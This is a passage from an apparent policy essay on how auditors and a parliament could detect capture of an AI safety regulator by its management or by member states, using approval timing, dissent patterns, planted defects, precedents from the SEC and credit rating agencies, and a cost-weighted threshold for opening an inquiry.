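If everyone knows that the auditors distrust approvals given in the last ten days before a launch, the auditors should also check for an unusually high number given eleven or twelve days before. Twenty-four approvals are too few for the ambulance inspectors' test, but the auditors could apply it to the laboratory's safety tests, which may produce thousands of scores close to a pass mark. They should also rule out harmless causes, such as the rounding of times by staff that gave one ambulance service a suspicious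 peak at every full minute.

Survey answers are the riskiest indicator to fake, because management has to coach the people who might expose it. If each of the authority's 60 staff had a 2% chance of telling an auditor about the coaching, the chance that at least one would tell is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If a recent dismissal had cut each person's chance to 0.5%, this would fall to 26%. The auditors could compare the answers with the original drafts of reports and ask departing staff whether anyone had told them what to say.

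Planted defects are harder for the authority to prepare for, unless somebody on the laboratory's team warns it. Its obvious response is to read every file more carefully, which the public wants anyway. But reviewers could also learn to spot altered tables without getting better at recognising danger, so the auditors should keep changing the type of defect.

### Management or a member state

The remedy depends on who has captured the authority. Replacing the delegates won't help if management controls the staff, and better reports won't help if a government controls its delegate. The table compares the traces that each kind of capture might leave. "Evidence" means that somebody has found a similar pattern in another institution, since nobody has yet studied a captured AI safety authority.

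| Indicator | Capture by management | Capture by member states |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and halts | The director's favourite projects pass and minor ones stop. Inference | Projects that matter to a powerful state pass. Some evidence, from the SEC |
| Dissent | All the delegates go quiet about the same models. Inference | Delegates support their own state's models. Evidence, from the International Court of Justice |
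| Published reasons | The reasons repeat the laboratory's submission. Evidence of copying, from nuclear licensing; inference that capture caused it | The reasons mention rival countries or secrecy more than test results. Inference |
| Timing | Approvals bunch before product launches. Evidence for legal deadlines, from drug regulation; inference for launches | Decisions follow elections, budgets and summits. Weak evidence for elections, from the SEC; otherwise inference |
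| Staff testimony | Staff report that managers softened their findings. Evidence of such reports, from drug and aviation regulators; inference about the motive | Staff notice nothing, because ministers speak directly to delegates. Inference |
| Planted defects | The authority misses defects in the director's projects. Evidence that reviewers are lenient to those who pay them, from Gujarat; inference for particular projects | The authority misses defects in one state's projects, or in those of two states that trade votes. Inference |

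The entries on the SEC come from two studies that Velikonja cites. Maria Correia found that firms that gave money to members of Congress on the committees overseeing the SEC were about half as likely to face enforcement. Jonas Heese found that the SEC was less likely to prosecute large employers, particularly in presidential election years if they were headquartered in politically important states.

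Both findings are correlations, so they fall short of Carpenter's standard of proof. They also show why the two columns can overlap. The firms in Correia's study gave money to politicians, who had power over the regulator. A laboratory could similarly persuade a minister that its model was vital to the country, and he would then instruct his delegate. The delegate's votes would look like the result of government pressure, even though the pressure had started with the laboratory. The investigator should ask who spoke to the minister before she decides who captured the authority.

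### The cost of being wrong

A false accusation can make an honest authority worse. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, provide some evidence of this. Many people blamed these agencies for inflated ratings before the financial crisis, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to hold them liable. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found that the agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings, issued more false warnings, and made less informative downgrades.

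Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) reports the study's finding that the agencies rated bonds as below investment grade 20% more often than before and issued false warnings nearly twice as often. When they downgraded a bond, its price fell only about half as much as before, which suggests that investors took the downgrades less seriously. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies had become more protective of their reputations.

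The effect isn't universal. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that one agency's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable after the same law. The agencies had faced new legal penalties as well as criticism, so an accusation alone might have less effect.

An AI safety authority could react as the agencies did with corporate bonds. Suppose three-quarters of proposals are safe, and an honest authority approves 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, so its discrimination is 0.75. After a newspaper calls it a rubber stamp, it approves 70% of the safe ones and 15% of the unsafe ones. It now refuses 44% of all proposals, up from 24%, and probably looks much more independent. But its discrimination has fallen to 0.55, and about half of the proposals it refuses are safe, up from about a sixth.

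Missing a real case of capture is likely to be worse, because people rely on the authority's approval. For example, a hospital may install a model it would otherwise have tested, and the harm may continue for years because nobody is looking for it.

The investigator can weigh these errors with a simple rule. She should act if the chance of capture is greater than

F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of acting against an honest authority and M is the cost of failing to act against a captured one.

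An inquiry that begins in private takes up some of an honest authority's staff time and causes some irritation. If missing a real case would be three times as bad as that, the threshold for opening an inquiry is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The 24 approvals alone would raise her estimate from 20% to about 24.5%, just short of the threshold. But the lack of dissent alone would raise it to 33%, so she should open an inquiry.

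A public finding of capture could destroy an honest authority's reputation or frighten it into needless refusals. Waiting a few more weeks does less harm, provided that a second panel reviews new approvals in the meantime. If a false finding would be nine times as bad as the delay, the threshold is 90%. Both the cautious estimate of 60% and the 75% from simple multiplication are well below that. To get from 60% to 90%, the inquiry would have to find evidence that is six times as probable if the authority is captured as if it is honest, such as an instruction, dated before a model's tests began, to approve that model. The investigator would also have to rule out carelessness. Parliament should choose both thresholds in advance, because they depend on how much it fears each error.

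Other fields make a similar distinction. *Honey authenticity* recommends that if a laboratory can't state how strong its findings are, it should mark its report as suitable only for further investigation. Bevan and Hamblin repeat an older remark that performance indicators are often "tin openers" rather than "dials", because they prompt questions without giving a reading. The approval rate, the votes and the timing likewise prompt questions about capture but don't measure it.

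The authority need not close even after a public finding of capture. Carpenter argued in ProMarket that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a system of regulation. If only one delegate takes orders, her government could replace her while the second panel rechecks the models she helped approve.

An authority that knew the threshold for an inquiry could also stage just enough dissent to stay below it. Parliament should therefore open some inquiries at random. This would make staging dissent less worthwhile, and an honest authority could undergo an inquiry without everyone concluding that it was under suspicion.
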